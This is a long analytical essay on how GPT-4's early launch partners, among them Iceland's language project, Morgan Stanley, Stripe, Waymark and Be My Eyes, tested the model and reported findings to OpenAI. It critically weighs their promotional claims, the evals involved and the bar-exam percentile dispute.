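GPT-4 was clearly better than its predecessors at some things. OpenAI shows three models' answers to what Donald Duck is called in Icelandic. GPT-3 gave a made-up name meaning "Donald the Fool", ChatGPT answered that the name was the same as in English, and GPT-4 gave the correct name, Andrés Önd. GPT-4 also used the language of a question to infer its context. When asked in Icelandic how many members sit in parliament, it answered 63, the number in Iceland's Alþingi, but when asked in English, it answered that the number depends on the country. OpenAI chose these examples, so they don't show how often GPT-4 got such questions right.

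OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 made grammatical errors in Icelandic, got facts about Icelandic culture wrong and wrote "translationese", wording that sounds like a translation from another language. In one printed example, someone asked GPT-4 whether Icelandic babies commonly nap outside in a pram. It correctly answered that they do and advised parents to watch the weather, but it wrote *fersk hrein vindur* for "fresh clean wind". *Vindur* is masculine, so both adjectives need masculine endings, and the corrected version has *ferskur hreinn vindur*. The corrector also restored a missing accent and word. The corrected text still has *nægur klætt* for "dressed warmly enough", which looks like another mistake.

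For RLHF, the volunteers chose between answers like this one and corrected them. This gave OpenAI a record of which answers native speakers preferred, along with corrected texts to train the model on.

In the technical report, GPT-4 scored 76.5% on MMLU in Icelandic and 85.5% in English under the same conditions, while GPT-3.5 scored 70.1% in English. Random guessing would score 25%. These results suggest that GPT-4 could read Icelandic well and use what it knew to answer. But the test was multiple choice, so it didn't measure whether GPT-4 could write Icelandic correctly, for example by putting the right endings on adjectives.

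The Icelandic score is also less precise than it looks, because OpenAI translated the questions with Microsoft's Azure Translate. Ingimundarson, Fridriksdottir and colleagues report in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* that Icelandic tests commonly contain severely flawed questions when they are machine-translated and nobody checks them. If bad translation made some questions unanswerable, GPT-4 probably read Icelandic better than its score suggests.

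Tests closer to the volunteers' concerns came later. Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* includes one in which models must inflect 300 pairs of adjectives and nouns, which GPT-4 got wrong in the wind example. In another, they must say whether a sentence contains a grammatical error. *An Icelandic Linguistic Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Ármannsson, Ingimundarson and Sigurðsson, 2025) found that leading models still had room for improvement on a set of questions written by native speakers.

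### Can a hundred examples teach a language?

OpenAI wrote that RLHF "produces results with just 100 examples". OpenAI contrasted this with Miðeind's earlier attempt to fine-tune GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, which had disappointing results. Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, Miðeind's chief executive, said that GPT-3 lacked the ability to write correct Icelandic.

The comparison is misleading, because both the method and the model had changed. A hundred corrections might well have improved GPT-4's Icelandic, which was already understandable, but they could hardly have taught the language to GPT-3, which had barely any Icelandic to build on. OpenAI also didn't report the results or publish scores from before and after the volunteers' work. In its story, OpenAI says there was still room for improvement after the first round.

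Additional text may have improved GPT-4's Icelandic more than corrections did. By September 2024, Iceland had given OpenAI access to over 4 billion words of good Icelandic. The ministry says OpenAI first used this text for GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4. In November 2023, the month GPT-4 Turbo came out, Miðeind announced that GPT-4's knowledge of Icelandic had improved. The timing is consistent with this explanation, though OpenAI could have changed other things.

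Miðeind also found a problem with how the model splits Icelandic into tokens. Tokens are word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 100,000, which a language model's developers derive mostly from English text. A common English word may be a single token, but an Icelandic word may need several, especially if it contains rare letters. Suppose a document takes 1,000 tokens in English and 2,000 in Icelandic. At OpenAI's launch price of 3 cents per 1,000 tokens, it would cost 3 cents for GPT-4 to read the English version and 6 cents to read the Icelandic one. The Icelandic version would also use up twice as much of the model's limit on how much text it can handle at once, and the part of the computation that grows with the square of the length would quadruple.

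OpenAI listed the price per token on its launch page but didn't mention that some languages need more tokens for the same text. According to the ministry, Miðeind's exchanges with OpenAI's developers helped improve later models, particularly GPT-4o, which had a larger and more multilingual vocabulary.

In a public trial at a meeting in Reykjavík in March 2023, GPT-4 also composed an Icelandic poem about small languages in the style of the *Hávamál*, a Viking-era poem, and translated it into English. ArcticToday's *The land of AI and fire* said that Iceland's poets might have nothing to fear for now.

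### How Morgan Stanley's assistant finds an answer

Morgan Stanley first became interested in an older model. Before an early meeting with OpenAI, McMillan gave it speeches by two of the bank's leaders and asked questions about them. He told Financial Advisor that its criticisms "just blew us away". This was more than a year before GPT-4's launch, so earlier models could already discuss a text they were given.

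Morgan Stanley's harder task was answering questions from a library of about 100,000 documents. The standard version of GPT-4 could handle 8,192 tokens, or about a dozen pages, so the bank couldn't give it the whole library. Instead, the bank used retrieval, in which other software finds relevant passages and the model reads only those.

In Financial Advisor, McMillan gave the example of an adviser who tells the system, in a full sentence, that a retired 70-year-old client needs an IRA rollover. An IRA is an American individual retirement account, and a rollover moves savings into it from another retirement plan. Morgan Stanley hasn't publicly described its software in detail, but systems of this kind usually work as follows.

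1. Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the documents into short passages. It converts each one into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. When the adviser asks about the rollover, the software converts the question in the same way.
3. It selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. These might include the bank's rollover procedure and a note on the withdrawals that US law requires from older savers.
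4. It sends GPT-4 the question and the passages, with an instruction to answer only from them.
5. GPT-4 writes an answer, and the adviser sees it with links to the documents. McMillan said that it would cover how to complete the rollover, why to do it and, where appropriate, a counterargument.

This is why the bank trained its advisers to write full sentences. An adviser who types only "IRA rollover", as they would have in the old search bar, leaves out the client's age and employment status, so the query contains nothing specific that would lead the software to select the note on older savers.

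It also explains where errors can come from. GPT-4 might be given the right passages and misread them, and the adviser can catch that by following the link. But if the software doesn't find the note on withdrawals, GPT-4 may write a clear answer, with genuine links, that leaves out something important, and checking those links won't reveal the missing document. The drink bottle whose calories were out of shot posed the same problem.

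Michael Wong, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, said it was an open question what the system would answer if someone asked about a subject on which the bank's researchers had no opinion. Morgan Stanley said at launch that answers would come "exclusively" from its own content, but telling a language model to use only certain documents doesn't guarantee that it will. GPT-4 had improved at this in OpenAI's own tests, but OpenAI didn't say how often it still failed.

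When Morgan Stanley's assistant went into general use in September 2023, advisers mostly asked it three kinds of question, according to material the bank gave Fortune (2023). Some were about research, such as the outlook for interest rates, and others were administrative, such as how to open an IRA. The rest needed specialised knowledge outside an adviser's usual field, such as how to help a client prepare for marriage. Advisers often wanted help with procedures, although the bank had stressed its insights into companies and markets in its launch announcement.

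### The bank's evals

Morgan Stanley tested the assistant on its own tasks. In one eval, advisers and prompt engineers graded GPT-4's summaries for accuracy and coherence, and the team used the grades to improve its prompts. In another, staff compared the model's answers with those of expert advisers. The bank also tested translation for clients who spoke other languages.

The bank also ran a fixed set of sample questions every day. Programmers call this regression testing, because it detects when something that used to work has stopped working. Suppose the team changes the retrieval software so that it finds the note on withdrawals. The change might also push out a passage needed to answer a question about transfers. Testing only the rollover question would show an improvement and miss the new failure, which the daily set could reveal. OpenAI was also regularly updating GPT-4, so answers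 could change even if the bank changed nothing.

Morgan Stanley staff took the results to OpenAI and asked how to change the retrieval methods. Financial Advisor wrote that advisers would train and fine-tune GPT-4, but most of the changes were probably to the prompts and software around it. OpenAI had agreed not to retain the bank's data, which was one of the first things people at the bank asked about.

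It is hard to tell how much of this testing took place before launch. The original story, as listed in OpenAI's *Customer stories*, was about organising the bank's "vast knowledge base". The page is now titled *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services* and covers products from 2024. OpenAI says there that the bank started with summary evals and added translation later, but *AI in the Enterprise*, OpenAI's guide for business customers, lists translation among the first three evals. This minor discrepancy shows that someone wrote these accounts later and made the story neater.

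Neither document gives the result of an eval. OpenAI published these figures instead:

- **Coverage.** David Wu, who leads the bank's AI product work, said that the system had gone from being able to answer 7,000 questions to answering effectively any question from 100,000 documents. The first number counts questions and the second counts documents, so they don't measure the same thing. Neither is an accuracy rate.
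- **Access to documents.** This rose from 20% to 80%. OpenAI doesn't say what the percentages are of. They could be the share of the library that the assistant can search, or the share of searches that find the right document.
- **Adoption.** More than 98% of adviser teams actively used the assistant. In its business guide, OpenAI turned this into 98% of advisers using OpenAI "every day", which is a much stronger claim. If one assistant in a team of five uses the tool occasionally, the team might count towards the first figure, but it would add no daily users to the second.

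Outside reports support growing use, but with less enthusiasm. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Morgan Stanley* reported that about 6% of the bank's roughly 16,000 advisers were using the tool in mid-2023, and that there were no quantitative results yet. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman that November, The Information reported that more advisers were using the chatbot but that some still found it easier to phone a human. During the crisis, the bank's executives had considered running the chatbot themselves but dropped the idea, partly because it wasn't clear how it would work without OpenAI's employees. By June 2024 the bank was giving the 98% figure, according to InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley's Open AI-powered solution for advisors has expanded* (2024).

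Morgan Stanley extended the approach in June 2024 with Debrief, which takes notes in client meetings, drafts follow-up emails and adds the notes to the client's record. The team tested it on different types of meeting to see whether it captured what people had agreed to do without adding errors. Advisers review what it writes. The consultancy Celent gave Debrief an award for emerging technology (*Morgan Stanley Wealth Management*, 2025). In October 2024 the bank launched AskResearchGPT, a research assistant for its investment bankers, traders and analysts, according to the business school IMD.

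Morgan Stanley was still advising OpenAI in 2026. That September, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for large financial firms, running on GPT-6 Astra, after working with the bank and the investment firm Evercore to choose its main features. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI relied on experts to tell a good demonstration from "a usable output" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*). The product gives detailed citations for the data it uses, much as the bank's assistant linked to its sources in 2023.

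OpenAI had already recommended on its launch page "grounding with additional context" for important uses, so retrieval wasn't new to the company. Morgan Stanley learned how to make retrieval work with a real library, including how to test it and how advisers had to phrase their questions.

### Stripe's fifty ideas

Stripe joined the GPT-4 trial in January 2023, according to its press release in FF News. It was already using GPT-3 to route customers' support requests and summarise their questions. The release also lists OpenAI among the AI companies using Stripe's services.

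Stripe took a hundred employees off their usual work in teams such as support, risk and documentation. They came up with 50 ideas, 15 of which led to strong prototypes by OpenAI's count. The day after launch, Reuters' *Fintech startup Stripe integrating OpenAI's new GPT-4* (2023) quoted a Stripe executive who said 14 were in progress.

Eugene Mann, who led the project, told OpenAI that Stripe wanted to learn where language models worked well "and where they still struggle". OpenAI's story covers only where they worked well and doesn't explain why the other 35 ideas fell short, which might have been the most useful thing Stripe learned. Perhaps GPT-4 failed at some of them, but others may just have been too expensive or of little use to customers.

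Stripe needs to know what its customers sell, but some of them, such as nightclubs, keep their websites "sparse and mysterious". Stripe had GPT-4 read the sites and write summaries. Mann said that when staff checked the results by hand, they found cases where "the humans were wrong and the model was right".

That is believable, since a person clicking through dozens of dull websites will miss things. But "better than human reviewers" needs more support than a few surprising cases. OpenAI doesn't say how many sites Stripe checked or how it chose them. If staff looked only at sites where GPT-4 and a reviewer disagreed, they would have missed any errors that both made. OpenAI's summary also says GPT-4 beat people at classifying businesses, whereas Mann was talking about describing them, and a good description doesn't guarantee the right category.

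The fraud claim is harder to assess. Stripe runs a developer community on the chat service Discord, where fraudsters sometimes try to get information out of other members. GPT-4 analysed the syntax of posts and flagged accounts for Stripe's fraud team to investigate. OpenAI doesn't report how many of them turned out to be fraudulent.

That number matters because most people in such a community are honest. In a community of 10,000 members with 20 fraudsters, if GPT-4 flagged 90% of the fraudsters and 2% of everyone else, it would flag 18 fraudsters and about 200 honest people. That might still be useful, since the team would have about 220 accounts to check instead of 10,000. But blocking those accounts automatically would shut out the honest people too. Judging people by their syntax might also be most unfair to developers writing in a second language.

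Stripe later used AI against fraud in a more controlled way, introducing an assistant in 2024 that drafts fraud rules from a business's plain-language description. The business can at least read a rule before using it, which it can't do with a model's impression of someone's writing.

Stripe's third main use was answering developers' questions from its technical documentation. Mann said that GPT-4 "just works out of the box" for this. According to OpenAI's launch page, Stripe measured the tool's accuracy using OpenAI's Evals software alongside human graders. Neither company included the score in its launch account.

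OpenAI also wrote on that page that it was using GPT-4 internally for customer support and content moderation, "with great impact". Stripe's support and fraud prototypes were therefore close to uses OpenAI already knew about. Stripe's work on business websites was more original.

### Sorting the findings

| Kind | Finding | In OpenAI's launch documents? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Unscripted conversation with language learners | No test of it | A product people could try, but no scores |
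| Ability | Describing a business from a sparse website | No | Stripe's word |
| Ability | Spotting suspicious accounts from their posts | One general mention of content moderation | Stripe's word |
| Limit | Grammatical errors in written Icelandic | No, only multiple-choice scores | A printed answer with corrections |
| Limit | Inefficient tokens for Icelandic | No | The Icelandic ministry's later account |
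| Method | Retrieval with fully worded questions | In general terms | Wide use at the bank, but no accuracy rate |
| Method | Daily tests on the bank's own questions | OpenAI offered software for writing such tests | OpenAI's later account |
| User need | Advisers' questions about procedures | No | The bank's material, given to a reporter |

Stripe's claims about websites and fraud are supported only by one employee's promotional statements on OpenAI's website. Morgan Stanley's document figures and OpenAI's claim that a hundred examples produce results in Icelandic also come only from promotional material. The Icelandic grammar errors are the best-supported finding of the four projects, since anyone who reads Icelandic can check the answer about the pram, and OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate the errors.

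## How did the partners' findings reach OpenAI?

When staff at Khan Academy or Morgan Stanley noticed something odd about GPT-4, they could call or message the people who worked on it. OpenAI was small enough for that in 2022, with a couple of hundred employees. Fortune's *OpenAI's former head of sales is entering VC* (2026) reports that it had only a couple of sales representatives when Aliisa Rosenthal became its first head of sales that June. As more people tried the model, OpenAI also collected corrected answers, records of what users asked, and tests written by outsiders.

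### A customer who wrote back within hours

The best-documented messages come from Nathan Labenz of Waymark, the video advertising company in the customer preview. Waymark had signed up for OpenAI's Innovation License in early 2022. Labenz recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that the fee paid for help from a solutions engineer, because customers often couldn't work out what to do with the models of the time. Waymark was soon mostly sending OpenAI comments instead of asking for help.

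Labenz got access to GPT-4 through an email from OpenAI. He quotes part of it in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay written days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023. OpenAI told customers that its models had become much better at writing, answering questions, editing, summarising and coding. It asked them "to not limit your testing to existing use cases" and to explore new features and products. So OpenAI already knew roughly what the model did well, and wanted customers to find new uses for it.

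He started with tasks that earlier models had failed. GPT-4 wrote a Waymark script from instructions alone. When he asked for opening sentences for children's stories, each exactly seven words long, it wrote them correctly. Earlier models couldn't count words reliably, which was a problem for Waymark because its commercials last 30 seconds. He then re-enacted conversations he had once had with a doctor, a dentist and an immigration lawyer, so he could compare GPT-4's answers with what the professionals had said. He reported the results to OpenAI on Slack as he went.

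In the essay, he writes that within hours he called GPT-4 "a paradigm shifting technology" and said its importance couldn't be overstated. On the podcast eight months earlier, having just reread his Slack messages, he said he made the second remark two days after he got access. The difference is trivial, but the rest of his story is hard to check because OpenAI's side of the conversation isn't public and he doesn't name anyone he dealt with.

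### Did OpenAI know what it had?

OpenAI then interviewed Labenz as a customer. Staff asked what he had done with the model, how it could be better, and whether it might be useful in knowledge work. He replied that he already preferred it to going to a doctor. According to his account on 80,000 Hours, staff said that OpenAI had previously made models it thought were a big deal, but people hadn't seen their potential, and that they weren't sure about this one.

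OpenAI's staff may not have been as unsure as they sounded. In March 2023, Labenz thought they had probably known all along that GPT-4 would be transformative, and were following a policy of not commenting on anything. He had asked whether managers had coached them to play it down, and they said no. By November he favoured a different explanation, guessing that most employees weren't yet using AI much themselves because earlier models hadn't been good enough to help with their work.

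In Khan's account, Altman and Brockman expected GPT-4 to excite people, so Labenz's enthusiasm probably wasn't news to OpenAI's leaders. It may well have been news to the people interviewing customers, and the details of how he used the model could have been new to everyone at OpenAI.

After about two weeks, he felt he had little more to tell OpenAI as a customer and asked whether he could join a safety review. Staff pointed him to the red team's Slack channel, which he already had access to. He counted about 30 participants, half of them active, whereas OpenAI reports more than 50 experts. Perhaps others joined later or worked outside that channel. For a time, he wrote about half the posts.

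One participant reported there that GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3. Labenz suspected that the prompt was at fault, and in such cases he posted alternatives that got much better results. His example shows how a poor prompt can lead a tester to report a wrong finding to the developer. He says OpenAI's staff offered little coaching of this kind, though some of the red teamers who spoke to the Financial Times had a higher opinion of the exercise.

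OpenAI also told the group not to run benchmarks, which Labenz found odd. He got around this by asking the model benchmark questions one at a time. At least twice that autumn, he read a new paper reporting that language models couldn't do a certain task, tried a few of its questions on GPT-4, and got answers he considered as good as a person's. The researchers couldn't have known this, since they had tested the models available to them.

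Labenz came to believe that OpenAI's models were growing more powerful faster than OpenAI was improving its ability to control them. He told a board member, and OpenAI then removed him from the red team for talking to outsiders. Waymark had had access to GPT-4 for more than two months by then, but the board member had only seen a demonstration and had never used the model. Evidently, a customer's findings could reach OpenAI's staff within minutes and still not reach the people who oversaw the company.

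In the essay, he doesn't link any change in GPT-4 to what he had said about its uses. He does say that Brockman quickly sent him a direct message in early March 2023, after he posted publicly about weaknesses in a version of GPT-3.5 the day after its release.

### Engineers, and what their time cost

Besides a Slack channel, larger customers got engineers on loan from the sales team. *OpenAI Gears Up for Business* reports that the team also sold dedicated server capacity to companies including Salesforce, at prices from $264,000 a year for GPT-3.5 to $1.584 million for the most powerful version of GPT-4.

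An engineer who works on a customer's product can see failures the customer might never report, such as a prompt that works on Monday but not on Tuesday. OpenAI's staff also helped customers directly, and wrote Khan Academy's first tutoring instruction. In *OpenAI sales leader says we see ourselves as AGI sherpas*, Goldman quotes Rosenthal saying that her sales staff had no quotas or commission and that one of their goals was to get customers' feedback "to improve our research, to improve our models".

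But there were few people to do it. In Genesis Accelerator's *The Launch OpenAI Never Planned*, Rosenthal says her first big corporate customer, which she doesn't name, took up 90% of her internal resources. She then began ranking customers by how many tokens they would use and how hard they were to work with. That makes sense for a sales team, but it is a poor way to find out what a model can do, because a small charity with an unusual use for GPT-4 would rank near the bottom.

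Rosenthal also recalls a large company that wanted to sign a $20 million deal immediately, with no use in mind, so that it could issue a press release. She pushed back. This happened in the rush after ChatGPT's release and didn't involve the six launch partners, but it shows how much a company could value an announcement with OpenAI, regardless of what the model did for it.

Customers also had reasons to hold back criticism. When the preview began, OpenAI was about to feature Waymark on its website as an early adopter. Labenz kept part of his story to himself for a year, partly because he feared damaging his relationship with OpenAI.

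### Separate staff for partners and for safety

OpenAI's credits for GPT-4V, a rough guide to who handled what, list seven people under "Launch partners, product, and deployment management" and three as leaders of red teaming. No one appears on both lists. But Raul Puri, one of the seven, also worked on safety systems and led the research engineering, and Nick Turley, another of the seven, also worked on evaluation data. A complaint from Be My Eyes could therefore reach a researcher through only a few people.

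The sales staff seem to have been further from the research. Rosenthal told Genesis Accelerator that she learned of ChatGPT's release the night before, when an executive messaged her on Slack and said it shouldn't really affect her team. If she heard about a launch that late, her staff probably couldn't have told customers in 2022 whether OpenAI already knew about a fault or was fixing it.

### From a WhatsApp group to a system card

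Blind testers sent their reports to Be My Eyes, which decided what to raise with OpenAI, and OpenAI decided what to publish. Khanmigo's early users were also supposed to flag errors, and their reports had to go through Khan Academy first.

Buckley, the chief executive of Be My Eyes, read some of the messages himself. In Tech.eu's *Be My Eyes is collaborating with OpenAI's GPT-4 to improve accessibility* (2023), he says half a dozen people had called the tool life-changing, and quotes a man who had written in a WhatsApp thread late the night before. A chief executive would naturally repeat such messages to a reporter. He was apparently blunter in private. Birchtree's *How Be My Eyes is working with OpenAI* quotes a Forbes interview in which he said his team gave OpenAI "very direct feedback", and that OpenAI acted on it in specific ways, including on laws and regulation. That probably refers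 at least partly to the dispute over faces.

OpenAI's GPT-4V system card condenses more than five months of this into five paragraphs, which include one concrete error, the nonexistent menu item, and a long quotation from a grateful tester. The passage is still unusually candid for an account of a partner's product, because it includes a failure, a disagreement about policy and what OpenAI decided to do about it.

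The red team's findings are easier to trace to changes in the model. OpenAI collected examples in which GPT-4V drew unjustified conclusions about people in pictures, had staff review them, and added them to the training data so that the model would refuse such requests. For the text version, it collected extra data on dangerous chemicals after experts had tested the model. OpenAI does not describe taking similar steps for the menu.

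### What a thousand alpha users asked

OpenAI could see how people used GPT-4V without relying on what they chose to report. The alpha, its trial of the model with developers, had more than a thousand testers over three months. OpenAI then examined samples of what users had sent to the model in July and August 2023, looking especially for requests to identify people, requests for medical advice, and attempts to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

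In about 20% of the sampled prompts, users asked for a general explanation or description of an image, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?". When OpenAI looked more closely, it found questions about diagnoses, treatments and taking medicines, along with several privacy problems. It paid particular attention to pictures of children and to guesses about people's health or feelings. OpenAI says it used the data to refine its evals, models and safeguards.

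The 20% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the size of the sample or say what the other 80% of prompts were about. If OpenAI picked the sample to find medical questions and CAPTCHAs, the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. OpenAI also counts "who is this?" as a general question, although it was worried about exactly this kind of request to identify someone.

Still, traffic can reveal things a partner wouldn't mention. Suppose a developer's app identifies garden plants, but some users photograph rashes on their arms instead. When OpenAI asks how the trial is going, the developer will talk about plants. The rashes might seem irrelevant or embarrassing, or the developer might not know about them. But they would be easy to see in a sample of the traffic.

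Traffic records have a different weakness, as they rarely show whether an answer was right. For the V8 bottle with its calories out of shot, they would show a clear question and a precise answer. OpenAI would have to inspect the photograph to notice the problem, whereas a user who later checked the bottle with a sighted friend could report it. Traffic records also omit questions people have given up asking. If blind users stop sending selfies because the app blurs them, demand for descriptions of faces will appear to fall.

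### Corrections sent as training data

Some partners gave OpenAI material for training, such as the Icelandic corrections and Khan Academy's tutoring examples. The Government of Iceland says Icelandic was the first language other than English in this phase of the GPT-4 project. AIPressRoom's *OpenAI Data Partnerships*, which reposts an OpenAI announcement, says the company also accepted legal documents from the nonprofit Free Law Project.

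Corrected answers can improve a model directly, without anyone having to explain the rule behind them, but they are less useful for measuring how common a problem is. When a volunteer corrects the adjective endings in the answer about the pram, OpenAI gets a good example of Icelandic grammar but would need a separate test to find out how often GPT-4 makes that mistake.

### Tests that anyone could submit

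OpenAI invited outsiders to send in such tests through its Evals project. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, the project was created on 23 January 2023, seven weeks before OpenAI made it public with GPT-4's launch. Contributors submitted their tests on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone could read them. OpenAI wanted tests that GPT-4 failed. From April it required at least 15 examples in each test and warned that it would probably reject any test on which GPT-4 scored above 90%. Some successful contributors received access to GPT-4 as a reward.

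The Icelandic team used the project to report a weakness that remained after their training (vthorsteinsson, 2023, *Added Icelandic inflection eval; JsonMatch eval function*). The username presumably belongs to Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, Miðeind's chief executive. In the eval, the model must inflect 300 phrases, giving eight forms of each (four cases, singular and plural).

One of the phrases is *refsiverð stjörnuleit*, roughly "punishable star search", which is so odd that the model has probably never seen it. A native speaker can still work out that the dative singular is *refsiverðri stjörnuleit*, because the endings follow a general pattern. The test helps distinguish a model that has learned the pattern from one that has memorised common phrases. According to vthorsteinsson, GPT-4 still lacked a "native feel" for Icelandic and couldn't do the task with high accuracy.

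An OpenAI employee approved the test on 27 October 2023. OpenAI's *Evals*, the project's introduction, says that staff review submissions when considering improvements to upcoming models, but this doesn't show that they acted on this one. OpenAI also reserved the right to use the submitted data to improve its services. If it trained a model on these 300 phrases, that model might pass the test without learning the grammar.

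An eval is easier to check than an anecdote, because other people can run it again. But the 90% rule meant that contributors could report only what GPT-4 did badly, not what it did surprisingly well. Many of the partners' discoveries also don't fit into a list of questions and correct answers. For example, it would have been hard to write an eval showing that pupils couldn't explain what they didn't understand. The project may since have become less important. As of May 2025, Ecosyste.ms had recorded no changes to it since December 2024.

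### Which findings changed something?

| What OpenAI received | What reportedly changed | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy's reports of wrong maths | OpenAI found and fixed mislabelled training data | Khan |
| Khan Academy's tutoring examples | OpenAI used them in training | A Khan Academy director |
| Icelandic corrections and texts | OpenAI trained GPT-4 and later models on them | OpenAI and Iceland's government |
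| Miðeind's discussions with OpenAI's developers | Later models handled Icelandic better | Iceland's government |
| Blind testers' objections to blurred faces | Be My AI could describe faces but not name people | OpenAI and Be My Eyes |
| Blind testers' reports of errors | Errors became rarer and less severe | OpenAI, without figures |
| Samples of alpha traffic | OpenAI refined its evals, models and safeguards | OpenAI, without details |

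The change in how the model handled faces has the best evidence, since users could see it themselves. The Icelandic training is also well supported, because both OpenAI and its partner describe it.

Stripe, Duolingo, Morgan Stanley and Waymark don't appear in the table. Their accounts describe better products and prompts, but don't trace a change in GPT-4 itself to anything the companies reported. The companies may have influenced the model in ways nobody recorded. OpenAI was also hearing from far more people by then, and on its GPT-4 product page it credits feedback from ChatGPT users.

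### Early partners since 2023

OpenAI has since had red teamers do some of the everyday testing that Be My Eyes' users did for GPT-4V. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and worked in four phases from March to June. In the last phase, 65 people used the voice feature in the iPhone app, to make the test more like real use. OpenAI asked them to explore the model's capabilities as well as its risks. But testers don't depend on the app the way a blind person reading a menu does, so they may not notice the same faults.

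Some customers now have their own tests ready when a model comes out, so they can tell OpenAI more precisely whether it is better at their work. Labenz had tested GPT-4 by trying one task after another through the night. Intercom, which makes customer service software, had eval results on GPT-4.1 within 48 hours of its release in April 2025, its scientist Pedro Tabacof told OpenAI. Intercom's AI agent, Fin, had been one of Rosenthal's first priorities in December 2022, because it would use many tokens and the company was easy to work with.

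Tabacof's public comment is much vaguer than the Be My Eyes passage. He said that GPT-4.1 had "a good mix of intelligence and latency" (the delay before a reply) for Intercom's customers, but he didn't say what the model got wrong. The Be My Eyes passage appeared in a document about safety, where OpenAI had a reason to discuss failures, whereas Tabacof was speaking in a story about a satisfied customer.

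In 2026, Morgan Stanley helped choose features for ChatGPT's financial version, a role closer to the arrangements of 2023. Be My Eyes, by contrast, now supplies data. Vision Monday's *Be My Eyes Announces Collaboration with Microsoft* reports that Be My Eyes agreed to give Microsoft videos from its platform for training, after removing personal details from the accompanying data, and barred Microsoft from using them for marketing. In February, Be My Eyes (2026) announced that its data would also help train Meta's models. Videos of real kitchens and streets could help models interpret the kind of badly aimed photographs that GPT-4V handled poorly, though they come without a tester's explanation of what went wrong.

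OpenAI has also offered customers a discount for sharing their data. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* reports that OpenAI charges $100 an hour to train a customer's own version of that model, and half as much if the customer lets OpenAI use the training data for future models.

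## Did the partners find things that red teams and researchers had missed?

The partners told OpenAI a good deal about GPT-4, but OpenAI may have known much of it already, and other outsiders were trying the same model at the same time. An ability counts as a partner's discovery only if it meets four conditions:

- GPT-4 had the ability at launch.
- OpenAI left it out of its launch documents.
- OpenAI didn't already know about it.
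- Somebody outside the partner confirmed it.

The test is strict because the evidence is weak: OpenAI kept changing the model, and most of the partners' accounts are promotional.

| Candidate | Present at launch? | Left out of launch documents? | New to OpenAI? | Confirmed by others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the controls on a blind person's microwave (Be My Eyes) | Probably | Yes | Unknown | Yes, in later interviews |
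| Explaining why an answer is wrong (Khan Academy) | Yes | Partly | Probably not | Yes, on medical questions |
| Replying in Bengali (Khan Academy) | Yes | No | Yes, according to Khan | Yes, by OpenAI |
| Describing a business from a sparse website (Stripe) | Yes, according to Stripe | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Unscripted conversation with language learners (Duolingo) | Yes | Partly | Unlikely | Anyone could try it |

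No candidate clearly passes. The usual obstacle is that OpenAI didn't list what its own staff had found, so "unknown" could hide either answer.

Bengali is an exception. By Khan's account, the reply surprised OpenAI, which then had months to evaluate the model in other languages and report the results. A partner's discovery could therefore fail the test because the partner shared it early and OpenAI took it seriously. Something similar happened with the bar exam.

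### Where the bar exam score came from

GPT-4's most famous score at launch came from work by two legal scholars and a software company. In December 2022, Daniel Martin Katz of Chicago-Kent College of Law and Michael Bommarito of Stanford's CodeX center published a test of GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam, which the model failed. Katz predicted that a language model could quite possibly pass that part within 18 months, according to Chicago-Kent's *Just the Beginning*, and one passed about three months later.

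For the next test, the two scholars worked with Casetext, which had recently launched a legal assistant called CoCounsel. LawNext (2023) reported that Casetext had confirmed that CoCounsel ran on GPT-4. Casetext was not one of the six launch partners, but like them it had early access, a product to sell and a reason to hope for a good result. Two of the four people who wrote up the test worked at Casetext.

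In *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2023) gave a preliminary version of the model the whole Uniform Bar Exam. Half the marks are for multiple-choice questions and half for essays and practical writing tasks. In the journal version (2024), they reported a total of about 297 points out of 400, enough to pass everywhere that uses the exam, with an average of 4.2 out of 6 on the written parts. OpenAI's figure of 298 comes from the same exercise, and OpenAI says in an appendix to its technical report that its collaborators at Casetext and CodeX ran the exam.

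Critics attacked OpenAI's additional claim that the score was in about the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for the percentile in OpenAI's documents. The researchers who ran the exam had mentioned in a footnote a chart from a recent sitting that put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile. Martínez found that a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois would give roughly that result. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 284 first-time candidates and 426 repeaters.

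Against July's candidates, the same score came out at about the 68th percentile. Martínez estimated that it would be at the 62nd among people taking the exam for the first time and around the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 would be at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. The last three figures rest on an assumption that scores follow a normal distribution. The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

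Martínez has the stronger argument, at least about the percentile. OpenAI didn't say which test takers it was comparing GPT-4 with, so "top 10% of test takers" means little. But he also reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score of 158 out of 200, and he questioned how the researchers graded the essays without showing that GPT-4 would have failed. His low estimate for the essays also fits OpenAI's other results, since GPT-4 scored only 2 out of 5 on both Advanced Placement English exams.

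An early user helped establish something true about GPT-4, though OpenAI published it with a comparison that was too flattering. The only reason not to count the finding as a discovery is that OpenAI included it in the launch documents.

### What Microsoft's researchers tried

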